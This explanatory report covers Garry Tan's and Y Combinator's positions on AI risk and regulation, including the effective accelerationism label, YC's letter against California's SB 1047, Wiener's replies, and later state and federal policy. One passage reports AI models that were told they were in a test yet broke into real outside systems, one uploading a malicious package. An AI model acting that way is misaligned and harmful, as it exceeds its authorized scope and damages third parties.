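# Garry Tan on AI Risk and AI Regulation

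## Garry Tan, Y Combinator and effective accelerationism

Garry Tan (born 1981) is a Canadian-American engineer and investor who has run Y Combinator (YC), a startup accelerator in San Francisco, since January 2023. Accelerators give new companies a small amount of money and a few months of advice in return for shares, and most of the companies YC now accepts build their products with AI. Tan opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take safety measures. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Tan has since argued for AI models that anyone can download and modify. He makes many of his political points on X, where he has more than 700,000 followers. His posts there are short and easy to over-read, so their dates and exact wording matter.

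### Career

Tan was born in Winnipeg and moved with his family to Fremont, California, in 1991. His father was a foreman in a machine shop and his mother a nursing assistant. He earned a degree in computer systems engineering at Stanford, worked at Microsoft, and became the tenth employee of the data-analysis company Palantir, whose logo he designed. In 2008 he co-founded Posterous, a blogging platform that went through YC's program. Twitter bought it in 2012 for $20 million.

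Tan was a partner at YC from 2011 to 2015. During that time he started a venture fund, Initialized Capital, with Harj Taggar and Alexis Ohanian. Its first fund, in 2012, held $7 million, and the firm raised $700 million in December 2021. *Garry Tan*, his official Y Combinator biography, puts the combined worth of the companies he has worked with at $226 billion. He returned to YC as president and chief executive when Geoff Ralston left.

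### How Y Combinator makes money

YC has invested in more than 5,000 companies since 2005, including Airbnb, Stripe and DoorDash. Tan has said that YC gets about 80,000 applications for some 800 places, and that it gives each company it accepts $500,000 for 7 to 10 percent of its shares. YC sees a return only if those shares become valuable, usually because the startup is bought by a bigger company or lists on a stock exchange. If YC takes 7 percent, later investors dilute that to 3.5 percent, and the company sells for $1 billion, YC gets $35 million, or 70 times its investment. Most startups return little or nothing, and a few sales of this kind cover the losses on the rest.

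This gives Tan a stake in AI rules, though sometimes an indirect one. A rule that applied to every company using AI would cost YC's startups directly. A $100,000 legal bill, for example, would be a fifth of YC's check. A law confined to the largest developers, as SB 1047 was, does not apply to a five-person company that rents someone else's model, but it could affect which models the company can get and at what price. This is why open-weight models matter. Anyone can download, run and modify their trained parameters (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), whereas a closed model stays on its developer's servers and customers pay to use it. If a law made developers reluctant to publish weights, startups would lose an alternative to the big suppliers.

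YC and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) use "Little Tech" to describe startups as a political interest separate from the largest technology companies. The term is both advocacy and description, since its main users are investors rather than founders.

A financial stake does not determine a person's opinion. Ralston, who held Tan's job until the end of 2022, launched the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund in 2025 and now works on AI safety. His main concern is biosecurity.

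### Effective altruism and effective accelerationism

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Some of its members concluded that advanced AI might kill or permanently disempower humanity, and donors connected with the movement have paid for much of the research and advocacy on that risk. Open Philanthropy was the largest of these donors in the early 2020s. Another is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

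The name "effective accelerationism" (e/acc) is a jibe at effective altruism (EA). The movement began in May 2022 with a handful of pseudonymous Twitter accounts. The most prominent was "Beff Jezos", whom Forbes identified in December 2023 as Guillaume Verdon, a former quantum computing engineer at Google. The movement's central demand is that people develop technology, above all AI, as fast as they can.

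Verdon's argument for this starts from physics. The journalist Io Dodds, in *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*, traces it to a contested proposal by the physicist Jeremy England that matter, including living things, tends to fall into forms that use up available energy faster. Verdon and his allies conclude that the purpose of civilization is to use more energy. In their view, capitalism has served that purpose so far, and artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at any task) would serve it better. But even if England is right about what matter tends to do, that doesn't establish what people ought to want.

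Proponents of effective accelerationism generally consider the risk of extinction from AI negligible. They also argue that even if it weren't, many AIs competing in a free market would contain the danger better than a government could. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, sees competition as the source of the danger. He told Dodds that competitive pressure and racing would decide how AI develops, whatever the founders' ideals. Whether rivalry between developers makes AI safer or more dangerous is a key disagreement between the two camps, and the movement's thermodynamic argument has no bearing on it.

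Many people who use the label mean something much milder. Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist who spoke to Dodds, takes it to mean that "progress can only be cured by more progress", and he worries openly about job losses. The founders say they favor research on aligning AI with human welfare. *Tech Strikes Back*, a sympathetic essay on the movement in The New Atlantis, quotes the co-founder known as Bayeslord as saying "we think reliability engineering is valuable work". *Effective obfuscation*, from the technology newsletter Citation Needed, is harsher and treats both EA and e/acc as easy ways for people in the industry to brand themselves as deep thinkers.

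A person who puts "e/acc" on a profile has sided against slowing AI down, but has not necessarily endorsed Verdon's cosmology, said that the risk is zero, or opposed safety research. Andrew Critch, who runs an AI safety company, told Dodds that many in the movement either don't believe in the extinction threat or think extinction would be acceptable. Those views are very different, and the label alone doesn't show which of them, if either, a person holds.

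### Tan's use of the label

Tan had added "e/acc" to his X profile by 7 September 2023, when The Irish Times named him and Marc Andreessen, the co-founder of a16z, as two users of the label. The newspaper also wrongly called Tan a co-founder of YC. According to the culture newsletter Studio Dirt, both men still had the label on their profiles that December, just after Forbes identified Verdon. In February 2024 Dodds listed Tan as a fan of the movement but did not quote him.

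Tan dropped "e/acc" from his X profile at some point in the next two years. A copy of the profile from 1 April 2026, in SuperX's *Get live statistics and analysis of Garry Tan's profile on X*, doesn't have it in the display name or the biography, which reads in part "SF Dem accelerating the boom loop". The "boom loop" is Tan's phrase for San Francisco politics, so "accelerating" is not necessarily a leftover from the earlier label. In a post of 1 January 2025 he used the phrase to describe a city with safe streets, strong schools and enough housing. He also said there that he would spend more of the year on startups and AI and in Washington.

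Tan does not appear to have explained why he dropped the label. He may have changed his mind about the movement, lost interest in a 2023 trend, or wanted the space for something else. "SF Dem" doesn't suggest a change in his politics. Tan has long called himself a moderate Democrat, and The New Atlantis reports that an informal Twitter poll found e/acc supporters split about evenly between left and right.

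### "EA just doing EA things"

Tan made his clearest remark on the people who warn about AI during the fight over SB 1047. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 15 July 2024) described a recent post in which Tan wrote "EA just doing EA things" in response to a list of EA-affiliated organizations that supported the bill, some of them funded by Tallinn.

The remark, quoted here in full, contains no estimate of how likely a catastrophe is and no objection to any clause of the bill. The implied complaint is that the bill's support came from one network behaving predictably, so readers should discount it. Hendrycks, whose center received money from Open Philanthropy, had made a similar argument about the other side, telling Bloomberg that venture capitalists would probably oppose the bill "irrespective of its content".

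Both men had a point. An endorsement is evidence for a bill only to the extent that the endorser is more likely to support a good bill than a bad one. If EA organizations would back any bill that restrains AI developers, their support should neither raise nor lower a reader's opinion of it. The same holds for opposition from investors who would fight any such bill. A reader who discounts both groups still has to judge the bill by its contents.

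Neither explanation fits everyone who took a side. Goldman lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose reputations rest on decades of work on neural networks, among the supporters. Opponents included the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief scientist, neither of whom was a venture capitalist.

### The OpenAI board crisis and the debate of September 2026

Two of the later reader questions about Tan concern episodes that made the quarrel between e/acc and its opponents front-page news. The first began on 17 November 2023, when the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, fired its chief executive Sam Altman. Some board members had ties to EA, and many e/acc supporters saw the firing as an attempt to halt AI progress. Andreessen posted "E/acc!" *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman* (Lichtenberg, 2023) collected other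 reactions from that weekend. Verdon, still posting as Beff Jezos, told founders to make sure their boards were "e/acc-friendly rather than EA-inclined". The investor David Sacks wanted founders and investors to replace the directors.

The ideological explanation proved weak. A person familiar with the board's thinking told Dodds that extinction risk had played little part in Altman's firing, and that the directors feared he was gathering power and escaping their oversight. Altman returned within days.

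No post by Tan about the firing has come to light, but he may still have written one, because he had posted about 70,000 times on X by April 2026 and the press reports very few of anyone's posts. He had some reason to care, since Altman ran YC before Ralston did. At a YC event in June 2025, Tan told Altman that OpenAI was "a true inspiration for any really, really ambitious person", according to the transcript in The Singju Post's *The Future of OpenAI, ChatGPT’s Origins, and Building AI Hardware*. The remark shows admiration for the company but is little evidence of whether he thought the board had been right.

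The second episode came in the second week of September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, writes that the post was more than another resignation because Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and was staying there, publicly agreed with Coxon. Hubinger estimated a more than 10 percent chance that AI kills all humans within a decade and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

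A counterattack followed quickly. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Tyler Johnston (2026) sorted more than 10,000 posts into nine lines of attack, each of which spiked just after Coxon resigned. One cast EA as a "doomer cult" ("doomer" is a dismissive word for people who expect AI may destroy humanity). Many of the posts came from accounts tied to a16z, industry-funded political groups and the White House, though commentators with no known industry ties also posted heavily. Johnston found the posts by searching for the attacks, so his data can show who repeated them and when, but it is harder to establish from the data whether anyone coordinated them.

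Tan's 2024 remark resembles the EA line of attack in a mild form, but there is no good basis for counting him as part of this campaign. No reply by him to Coxon or Hubinger has surfaced, and his remark was a joke about a California bill, made two years before the claim about the next decade.

### Whether Tan argues that the risk is low

On this evidence, Tan has not explained why the safety researchers' arguments fail, or not in a form that others could test. His remark about EA concerns who was speaking. By displaying "e/acc" he opposed slowing down, but he didn't say why. According to the blurb for an undated Barron's video interview, *Y Combinator CEO on How AI is Changing What Startups Build*, he calls himself "AI-pilled" and remains optimistic despite AI's risks. Someone could be that optimistic while believing there is a 1 percent chance of disaster, and some people in the industry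 are that optimistic at 10 percent. Tan gives no number in any of these places.

His manner on X may be part of the reason. Gazetteer SF's *Into the Garryverse* (2026) contrasts his swashbuckling posts with his June 2026 interview with Newsom for Garry's List, his political nonprofit, in which he mostly nodded along. So a five-word post is a poor guide to what he would say if pressed for an hour.

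People on the safety side reply to arguments about funding that a claim about AI is true or false regardless of who pays the person making it. Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, also offers evidence that the worry extends well beyond interested parties. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Alexander is rebutting the theory that AI companies spread fear to raise their own value, which is different from Tan's charge. But the survey is relevant to Tan's charge too, because a single philanthropic network is unlikely to explain the opinions of that many academics. The survey doesn't show that the academics are right, since they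 may be poor forecasters. It may also overstate how common the worry is, since researchers who worry about AI may be more willing to answer questions about it.

The accelerationists can fairly reply that funding determines which worries get institutes, fellowships and lobbyists. A legislator who sees twenty organizations behind a bill ought to know if one or two donors support most of them, because the twenty endorsements may then reflect only a few independent judgments. Émile Torres, a philosopher and former insider who is hostile to both movements, described EA to Dodds as an ecosystem with billions of dollars behind it. Even Johnston, who thinks the backlash is largely the industry's work, grants that "any powerful interest group deserves skepticism".

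Johnston also argues that the accusation applies to the accusers. If Tallinn's grants are a reason to look harder at the groups that supported SB 1047, then YC's shares in thousands of startups are a reason to look harder at YC's opposition to the bill. There is nothing more to examine in Tan's joke about these financial interests. The objections to the bill's text are in a letter that YC organized in June 2024.

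## Y Combinator's letter against SB 1047 and Scott Wiener's reply

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator whose San Francisco district includes YC, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the Senate passed it 32–1 in May. The Assembly's privacy committee then rewrote much of it. According to the legislation tracker LegiPlex, the committee voted 8–0 on 18 June and its amendments entered the bill on 20 June, about when YC's letter came out. Wiener answered YC on 1 July, two days before the next round of amendments, so the 20 June text is the right one for judging who described the bill correctly.

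### What the bill required in June 2024

The bill applied to developers of "covered models". According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a newly trained model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The committee put the first figure at roughly ten times the computing power used to train any model then in existence. A company could also create a covered model by fine-tuning an existing one (training it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, with no dollar minimum. From 2027 a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, could change both operation counts but not the $100 million figure.

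Before training a covered model, its developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol with specific tests. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm" and put reasonable safeguards in place. Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also included mass casualties or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting on its own in a way that would be a serious or violent felony if a person did it. If an unreasonable risk of such a harm remained, the developer could not release the model.

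The chief technology officer or someone more senior then had to certify compliance to the Frontier Model Division, under penalty of perjury, within 30 days of release and every year afterwards.

Only the state's Attorney General could sue. The committee appears to have left the enforcement section unchanged from the 5 June version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Under that section, a court could award damages, order a shutdown, and impose a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the model's computing cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. It could issue an injunction or order the model's deletion only after actual harm or during an imminent threat to public safety, but it could impose civil penalties without either.

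### The letter

More than 140 founders of AI startups signed YC's letter. Geek News Central's *‘Little Tech’ Brings A Big Flex To Sacramento* (2024) quotes a passage of the letter and relays Politico's report that YC had not taken a public position on the bill before. A separate coalition letter on the same page criticizes the bill's "limited duty exemption", a form of self-certification that the committee had just voted to delete.

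Wiener was conciliatory at first. *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (Gardiner and Korte, 2024) reported that he professed great respect for Tan and YC but thought their position rested on inaccuracies. Ten days later, Wiener (2024) was harsher in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, complaining that he had asked YC for advice in 2023 and was still waiting for a detailed proposal. YC had asked for a "balanced approach" that would burden AI no more than earlier technologies. Wiener replied that neither YC nor Andreessen Horowitz had offered a realistic alternative for reducing the risk of a catastrophe.

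Tan was running YC when it sent the letter, but the wording of any post he wrote to promote it has not surfaced. Wiener complained about "social media posts" by YC and Andreessen Horowitz but did not attribute any to Tan. The claims that follow are YC's, and some of the arguments defending them come only from Andreessen Horowitz.

### Jail for failing to foresee misuse

YC wrote that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener called this a scare tactic. He answered that perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, so a good-faith mistake or a wrong prediction about a model doesn't qualify, and neither does harm the model later causes. He had explained this a month before YC's letter, in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024).

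The critics had some basis for concern, because the executive had to swear to judgments as well as to facts such as the tests performed. The judgments covered the critical harms a model "may reasonably cause or enable" and the risk that the safety protocol would fail to prevent them. In *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a reply to Wiener dated 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz conceded that he was "generally correct" about perjury, and described California's standard as willfulness combined with knowledge of the facts. The firm still expected executives to worry about leaving out some remote danger. It predicted that their lawyers would tell them to list every risk imaginable, which would make the certificates less informative.

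This prediction about cautious executives is plausible and a good reason to redraft the clause, but it doesn't make YC's sentence true. An executive who had never thought of a particular misuse could not knowingly lie about it. The clause applied to people who knew of a serious danger, or knew that their company had skipped its tests, and swore otherwise.

### Liability for startups

On liability, Wiener argued that startups fell outside the bill because they didn't train $100 million models, and that anyone harmed by an AI model could already sue its developer under ordinary negligence law, whatever the model's size.

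Andreessen Horowitz replied that many AI startups had raised well over $100 million. That is true, but the bill counted computing costs for a single model, and a company can raise far more than that without training a model that expensive. The firm also argued that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. The June text doesn't support this. It placed the main duties on developers, defined as those who performed the initial training of a covered model or fine-tuned one past the compute threshold. Still, Wiener's "only large labs, not startups" was a generalization, because a small two-year-old company that spent $100 million on one sufficiently large training run would have been covered.

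Wiener also understated the new liability. He wrote that the Attorney General could sue "if and only if" a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe then occurred. But the civil penalties in the enforcement section didn't depend on any harm, and his own letter in May had listed them separately from damages after a catastrophe. The bill also expressly added its duties to those in other laws, so it didn't replace the negligence law he described. It exposed large laboratories to real new liability, though it made little difference to small startups.

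### Companies leaving California

YC argued that companies outside California would be "free from this burden as written", which would give developers a strong incentive to leave. Wiener answered that the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state, wherever it was headquartered, as California's data privacy law does.

Neither description is in the June text, whose definition of "developer" doesn't mention location or doing business in California. Andreessen Horowitz noticed the gap and argued that developers could escape the bill by moving, because courts presume a state's laws stop at its borders. Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm, read the July version as covering companies that train or provide covered models in California. On that reading, a laboratory that moved to Texas but kept selling to Californians would still have to comply, so it would gain little by moving. Wiener's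 account of the likely effect is more convincing than YC's, though he should have put the rule in the bill.

The two sides also disagreed about whether regulation drives technology companies away. Wiener pointed to San Francisco's recovery after predictions that Miami and Austin would replace it. Andreessen Horowitz cited Tesla's move to Texas and the technology jobs that San Francisco and San Jose lost between 2022 and 2023. Housing costs, interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom affected all three, so these examples are weak evidence about the effect of a safety evaluation.

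### The compute threshold and vague definitions

YC objected that the number of operations might not reflect the abilities or dangers of future models. Wiener said he understood the concern but defended the threshold as a clear way to exclude models that existing evidence suggested were safe. He noted that the state could revise it starting in 2027.

The Assembly committee gave YC more support here than Wiener did. It thought that a model trained with 10^25 operations, the European Union's threshold, might one day cause a critical harm, while models at 10^26 might prove harmless. It was more worried about fine-tuning. OpenAI had said that 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (fragments of text), were enough to start changing a model's behavior. Leaked figures of uncertain reliability put GPT-4's training at 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many. Yet the bill left the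 original developer responsible for a model until someone else had fine-tuned it with nearly a third of the minimum compute for a covered model. The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee a model's safety across that range of fine-tuning.

YC was right that the threshold was crude, but a crude threshold can be too lax as easily as too strict, so the objection alone doesn't favor less regulation. Andreessen Horowitz predicted that growing computing power would soon bring startups under the bill, just as 1990s export limits on supercomputers would now apply to a phone. It left out the $100 million cost floor. As computing gets cheaper, a training run of a given size falls below that floor, and the bill no longer covers it.

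YC's argument was weaker when it warned that courts could apply the bill to Google's search algorithm or to "even pedestrian software". The definition of an AI model was broad enough to include a recommendation algorithm, but a program had to pass both the compute and the cost tests before the bill imposed any duties on its developer. Wiener's retort that the bill never used the term "frontier model" was a quibble, since the bill created a Frontier Model Division. YC's complaint about loose wording applies better to phrases such as "unreasonable risk" and harms of "comparable severity", which judges would have had to interpret. Wiener replied that he had tried to make the language as tight and clear as possible, and he invited YC to suggest better wording. In his open letter of May, he had argued that the bill was more specific than existing negligence law, which requires only reasonable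 care.

### A ban on open source

YC warned that the shutdown and evaluation rules "could function as a de facto ban on open-source AI development".

A developer cannot shut down copies of a model that other people have downloaded, so a duty to do so would rule out publishing its weights. The 5 June version gave some grounds for this fear. Its definition of a full shutdown covered copies on machines held by "a person that operates a computing cluster", with an exception that was hard to follow. Before Wiener replied, the committee replaced this with a duty to shut down only the developer's own model and the copies and derivatives it controlled, so the rule did not prevent developers from releasing weights.

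The evaluation rule was a bigger obstacle. A developer could not release a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative, including a version fine-tuned by someone else, could enable a critical harm. A company that sells access through its own servers can watch for abuse and withdraw the model, but one that publishes weights has to judge in advance what other people will do with them and cannot take them back. Reason, a libertarian magazine, predicted that developers would keep their models closed to avoid lawsuits. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said an earlier draft would not ban any existing open model but would gradually phase out open models near the frontier.

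Mozilla (2024) shared the investors' concern and wrote to Wiener jointly with EleutherAI and Hugging Face, two organizations central to open AI development. The three groups supported responsible development but wanted the bill changed so that it would not harm the open-source community.

"Ban" was still the wrong word, because no public model had reached 10^26 operations, so the bill didn't cover any open-weight model that a startup could download in June 2024. Andreessen Horowitz later listed Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B among models already past a threshold, but it used the 3 × 10^25 figure, which applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered. The bill could plausibly have hurt startups later, if Meta or another company decided that publishing its next, larger model wasn't worth the legal risk. Whether that would have been a loss depends partly on how dangerous the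 model would have been.

### Two examples

Suppose a startup spends $2 million on computing power to adapt an open-weight model. If the original isn't a covered model, the bill imposes nothing. If it is, the startup's duties depend on how many operations it uses. At a price of $100 million for 10^26 operations, $2 million buys 2 × 10^24, one fifteenth of the fine-tuning threshold. The startup has made a derivative and isn't a developer under the bill, so it doesn't have to write a protocol or sign a certificate. Its customers can still sue it for negligence, as they could before.

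The June text had a flaw, however. If computing became fifteen times cheaper, the same $2 million would buy 3 × 10^25 operations, and the startup would become a developer with all the duties of a large laboratory. An original model that had cost more than $100 million when it was trained would still be covered.

If a laboratory spent $150 million on computing power for a model above 10^26 operations and released it in 2026 without the required evaluation, it would be in violation from the day of release. The Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to $15 million, or $45 million for a repeat violation, even if the model had caused no harm. If the model then caused a catastrophe, the court could also award damages to the victims, including punitive damages, and order the laboratory to shut the model down and delete it. An executive who had sworn that the evaluation took place, knowing that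 it hadn't, could be prosecuted for perjury. If the laboratory had instead run a careful evaluation and honestly missed the danger, no one would have committed perjury, and the laboratory could argue that its safeguards had been reasonable.

### Whether responsibility lies with the misuser

YC based its objections on the general principle that responsibility for misusing a language model "should rest with those who abuse these tools" and not with developers, who, it said, cannot predict every application. This principle has a good deal of merit, since a person who builds a weapon with a model's help has made a choice that the developer didn't make, and existing law already punishes it. But unpredictability excuses developers only for misuse they could not have foreseen. It does not excuse a laboratory that found a danger in testing and released the model anyway, or avoided testing so as not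 to find one. Punishing the attacker afterwards is also a poor remedy for mass casualties, since the attacker may be dead and will not be able to compensate the victims.

The principle is less useful when nobody misuses anything. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. No one running the tests had intended to attack a real target. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

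A defender of YC could say that the people who made the configuration error should be held responsible. That seems right, but it blames them for carelessness, which is the kind of fault YC did not want developers blamed for. The defender could also say that YC was writing about misuse, and that ordinary product liability can deal with malfunctions. This is a better answer, but it means the principle was never an objection to the whole of SB 1047, because the bill's critical harms included damage from a model acting on its own. The 2026 incidents don't show that the bill would have prevented anything. No harm reported from them approaches mass casualties or $500 million of damage, and the most relevant provision would probably have been the duty to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

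### The August amendments and the veto

The Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill on 15 August with what Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) called significant changes. The amendments removed the perjury clause, and Futurism's *Responsibly Party* afterwards described the bill as carrying civil but not criminal penalties. The new text also closed the fine-tuning gap. According to thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047*, a company that adapted a covered model now took on a developer's duties only if it spent at least $10 million on additional computing power. The startup in the first example would have been exempt from those duties even if computing had been much cheaper. The final text also limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, which brought the bill closer to Wiener's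 description of it in July.

Legislators had thus removed the provision behind YC's most alarming claim. YC can't take sole credit, because the California Chamber of Commerce had complained of "potential criminal liability" before YC's letter, and Andreessen Horowitz raised the same objection in August. Opposition continued after the changes. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state, much as YC had argued in June.

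The Assembly passed the bill 48–16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved the final version 30–9 the next day. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In the passage of his veto message that the Assembly privacy committee quoted in *SB 53* (2025), he agreed with Wiener that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and called for safety protocols and enforceable consequences. But he objected that the bill lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He also said that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public false confidence, because smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous.

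YC had also doubted the compute threshold, but it would hardly have welcomed Newsom's conclusion, since a law that covered smaller models could apply to startups. Newsom did not adopt YC's claim about jail or its principle that only people who misuse AI should be held responsible. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener's office summed up the criticisms as "that the bill doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". In the same release, Teri Olle, whose organization co-sponsored the bill, blamed the technology industry's money and influence. Lobbying may well have mattered, but OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz and several trade associations also opposed the bill, and there is no evidence that YC's letter decided the outcome. Newsom then convened a group of experts on frontier models, whose report became the basis for Wiener's narrower 2025 bill,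 SB 53.

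## Y Combinator in state and federal AI policy

### What Tan asked of Washington in 2024

Tan was new to federal politics when he spoke at the Economic Club of Washington, D.C., on 22 May 2024, a month before YC's letter against SB 1047. He thought it was his third visit to the city. His main request, according to the club's transcript, *Executive Conversation* (2024), was for open markets. He would rather see 10,000 companies worth a billion dollars each than 10 worth a trillion each. Both add up to $10 trillion, so he cared about how many people got to own and run the companies. He had "nightmares" about a few AI models becoming so dominant that founders could no longer compete.

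He also said more about AI risk in the talk than in his posts from that period. He said there "likely are risks around bioterror" and risks of cyberattacks. But he worried that rules written for "a sci-fi concern" would leave a few models in control of the market. He didn't say which dangers he considered science fiction. Biological weapons and cyberattacks, which he took seriously, were two of the harms SB 1047 aimed to prevent.

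When an audience member asked about responsible AI, Tan answered that "regulation is likely necessary". He supported the work of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and thought large parts of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI were probably on the right track because they weren't too prescriptive. He cited some California bills as examples of bad regulation. His views on federal policy were therefore hard to infer from the "e/acc" label he had displayed on his profile eight months earlier.

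In *Why YC went to DC* (3 June 2024), Tan asked lawmakers to favor open-source models, to require the largest companies to make their products work with rivals' products and stop favoring their own, and to support a federal ban on agreements that keep employees from joining competitors. The last two are fairly strict regulations. On open models, he wrote that fears about bad actors "have so far proven to be overblown", but he cited no evidence. He thought it far more dangerous for lawmakers to close off AI development, but didn't explain how he had weighed a less competitive market against a possible attack.

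No similar assessment by Tan of President Trump's AI policy has surfaced. He testified to a Senate committee on 1 April 2025, but the testimony quoted in Gazetteer SF's *Mr. Tan goes to Washington* was about Apple. Tan said the company's "monopolistic control" over its Siri assistant kept customers from using "cutting-edge generative AI". The next day, YC helped launch a coalition that praised Trump's policy.

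### The American Innovators Network and the pause on state laws

YC, Andreessen Horowitz and three AI companies started the American Innovators Network on 2 April 2025. Axios reported that the network would register to lobby and would work on state and federal policy. Luther Lowe, YC's head of public policy, said at the launch that "six or so huge companies can't be the ones dictating policies". A press release from the American Innovators Network (2026) lists more than 30 partners, including YC. The network's statements don't show that each partner approved the wording, so they are weak evidence of what Tan thinks.

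The network's first big federal cause was a pause on state AI laws. R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* explains that a provision in the House budget bill would have stopped states and cities for ten years from enforcing laws aimed specifically at AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, sought a pause in the Senate's version. The network supported him in *AIN Calls on Senators to Support Pause on State AI Regulation*, calling a "patchwork" of state rules "a complete barrier to entry for startups". It promised to have supporters in all 50 states contact their senators.

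The argument against a patchwork of state AI laws is about fixed costs. Suppose complying with one state's law costs any company $20,000 a year in legal work. Fifty different laws would cost $1 million a year, which is twice YC's investment in a startup but only 0.01 percent of revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales. A rule that treats both companies alike can therefore help the larger one. But the cost falls sharply if states copy each other, because most of the work for the second state is already done. If a law exempts small companies, a startup only has to confirm that it qualifies.

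At least 38 states had passed some kind of AI law by late 2025, according to *Trump's Executive Order on AI Creates a Dangerous Regulatory Vacuum*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. The center conceded that differing rules create compliance problems.

Emily Peterson-Cassin of the activist group Demand Progress was less sympathetic. She told TechCrunch that companies comply with different state regulations all the time, and that the most powerful companies in the world can certainly do it (*Congress might block state AI laws for a decade*). Her argument is a good answer to Google or Meta, but not to a company with five employees.

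A better objection is that the pause would have suspended state rules without putting a federal standard in their place. General laws on fraud, negligence and discrimination would still have applied, but a state that found a problem specific to AI could have done little about it for a decade. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, wants Congress to set minimum rules and let states go further. He argues in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug* that independent regulators working in parallel will find solutions that a single one would miss. His plan would provide a federal standard but leave startups with different rules in different states, which is what the network most wants to avoid.

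The House passed the ten-year pause, but the Senate then voted 99–1 to remove it, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025). Given that margin, nearly every senator who had favored a pause must have voted to drop it. The vote is therefore better evidence of the provision's political prospects than of the merits of the patchwork argument.

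### SB 53 and Geoff Ralston's support for it

Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's successor to SB 1047, on 29 September 2025, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) called the bill a "very light-touch approach" based on transparency. The table compares SB 53 with the version of SB 1047 that YC's letter criticized.

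| | SB 1047 (June 2024) | SB 53 (as passed) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with more than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Release of a dangerous model | Prohibited if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained | No prohibition, but the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessment |
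| Deadline for reporting safety incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10 percent of the model's computing cost, or 30 percent for later violations | $1 million |

SB 53 requires large developers to write and publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and then follow it. The state doesn't set a standard for the plan. The bill doesn't require developers to be able to shut a model down or to submit a sworn certificate, so YC's warnings about jail and a de facto ban on open source do not apply to it. Zeff (2025) writes in *California lawmaker behind SB 1047 reignites push for mandated AI safety reports* that SB 53 also does not make developers liable for the harm their models cause.

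SB 53 could reach further than SB 1047 in one respect, because it has no minimum computing cost. A company with little revenue that trains a model above 10^26 operations still has to publish a short transparency report and report serious incidents. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will be able to train models that large. Most YC startups are far from that scale. At $100 million for 10^26 operations, YC's entire $500,000 investment would buy 0.5% of the computing needed.

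No statement by Tan or by YC itself on SB 53 has surfaced. The committee's summary names several trade groups that opposed the bill or wanted amendments, but not YC or the network. After Newsom signed it, the network said in *“Little Tech” Responds to Governor Newsom Signing SB 53 Into Law* (2025) that it shared the aim of transparency but objected to states regulating AI "at the model level". A month later its director, Vanessa Day, went further in *How California just got AI regulation all wrong* (2025), warning of "disproportionate burdens on startups and small businesses". She didn't mention that the law's main duties begin at $500 million in revenue.

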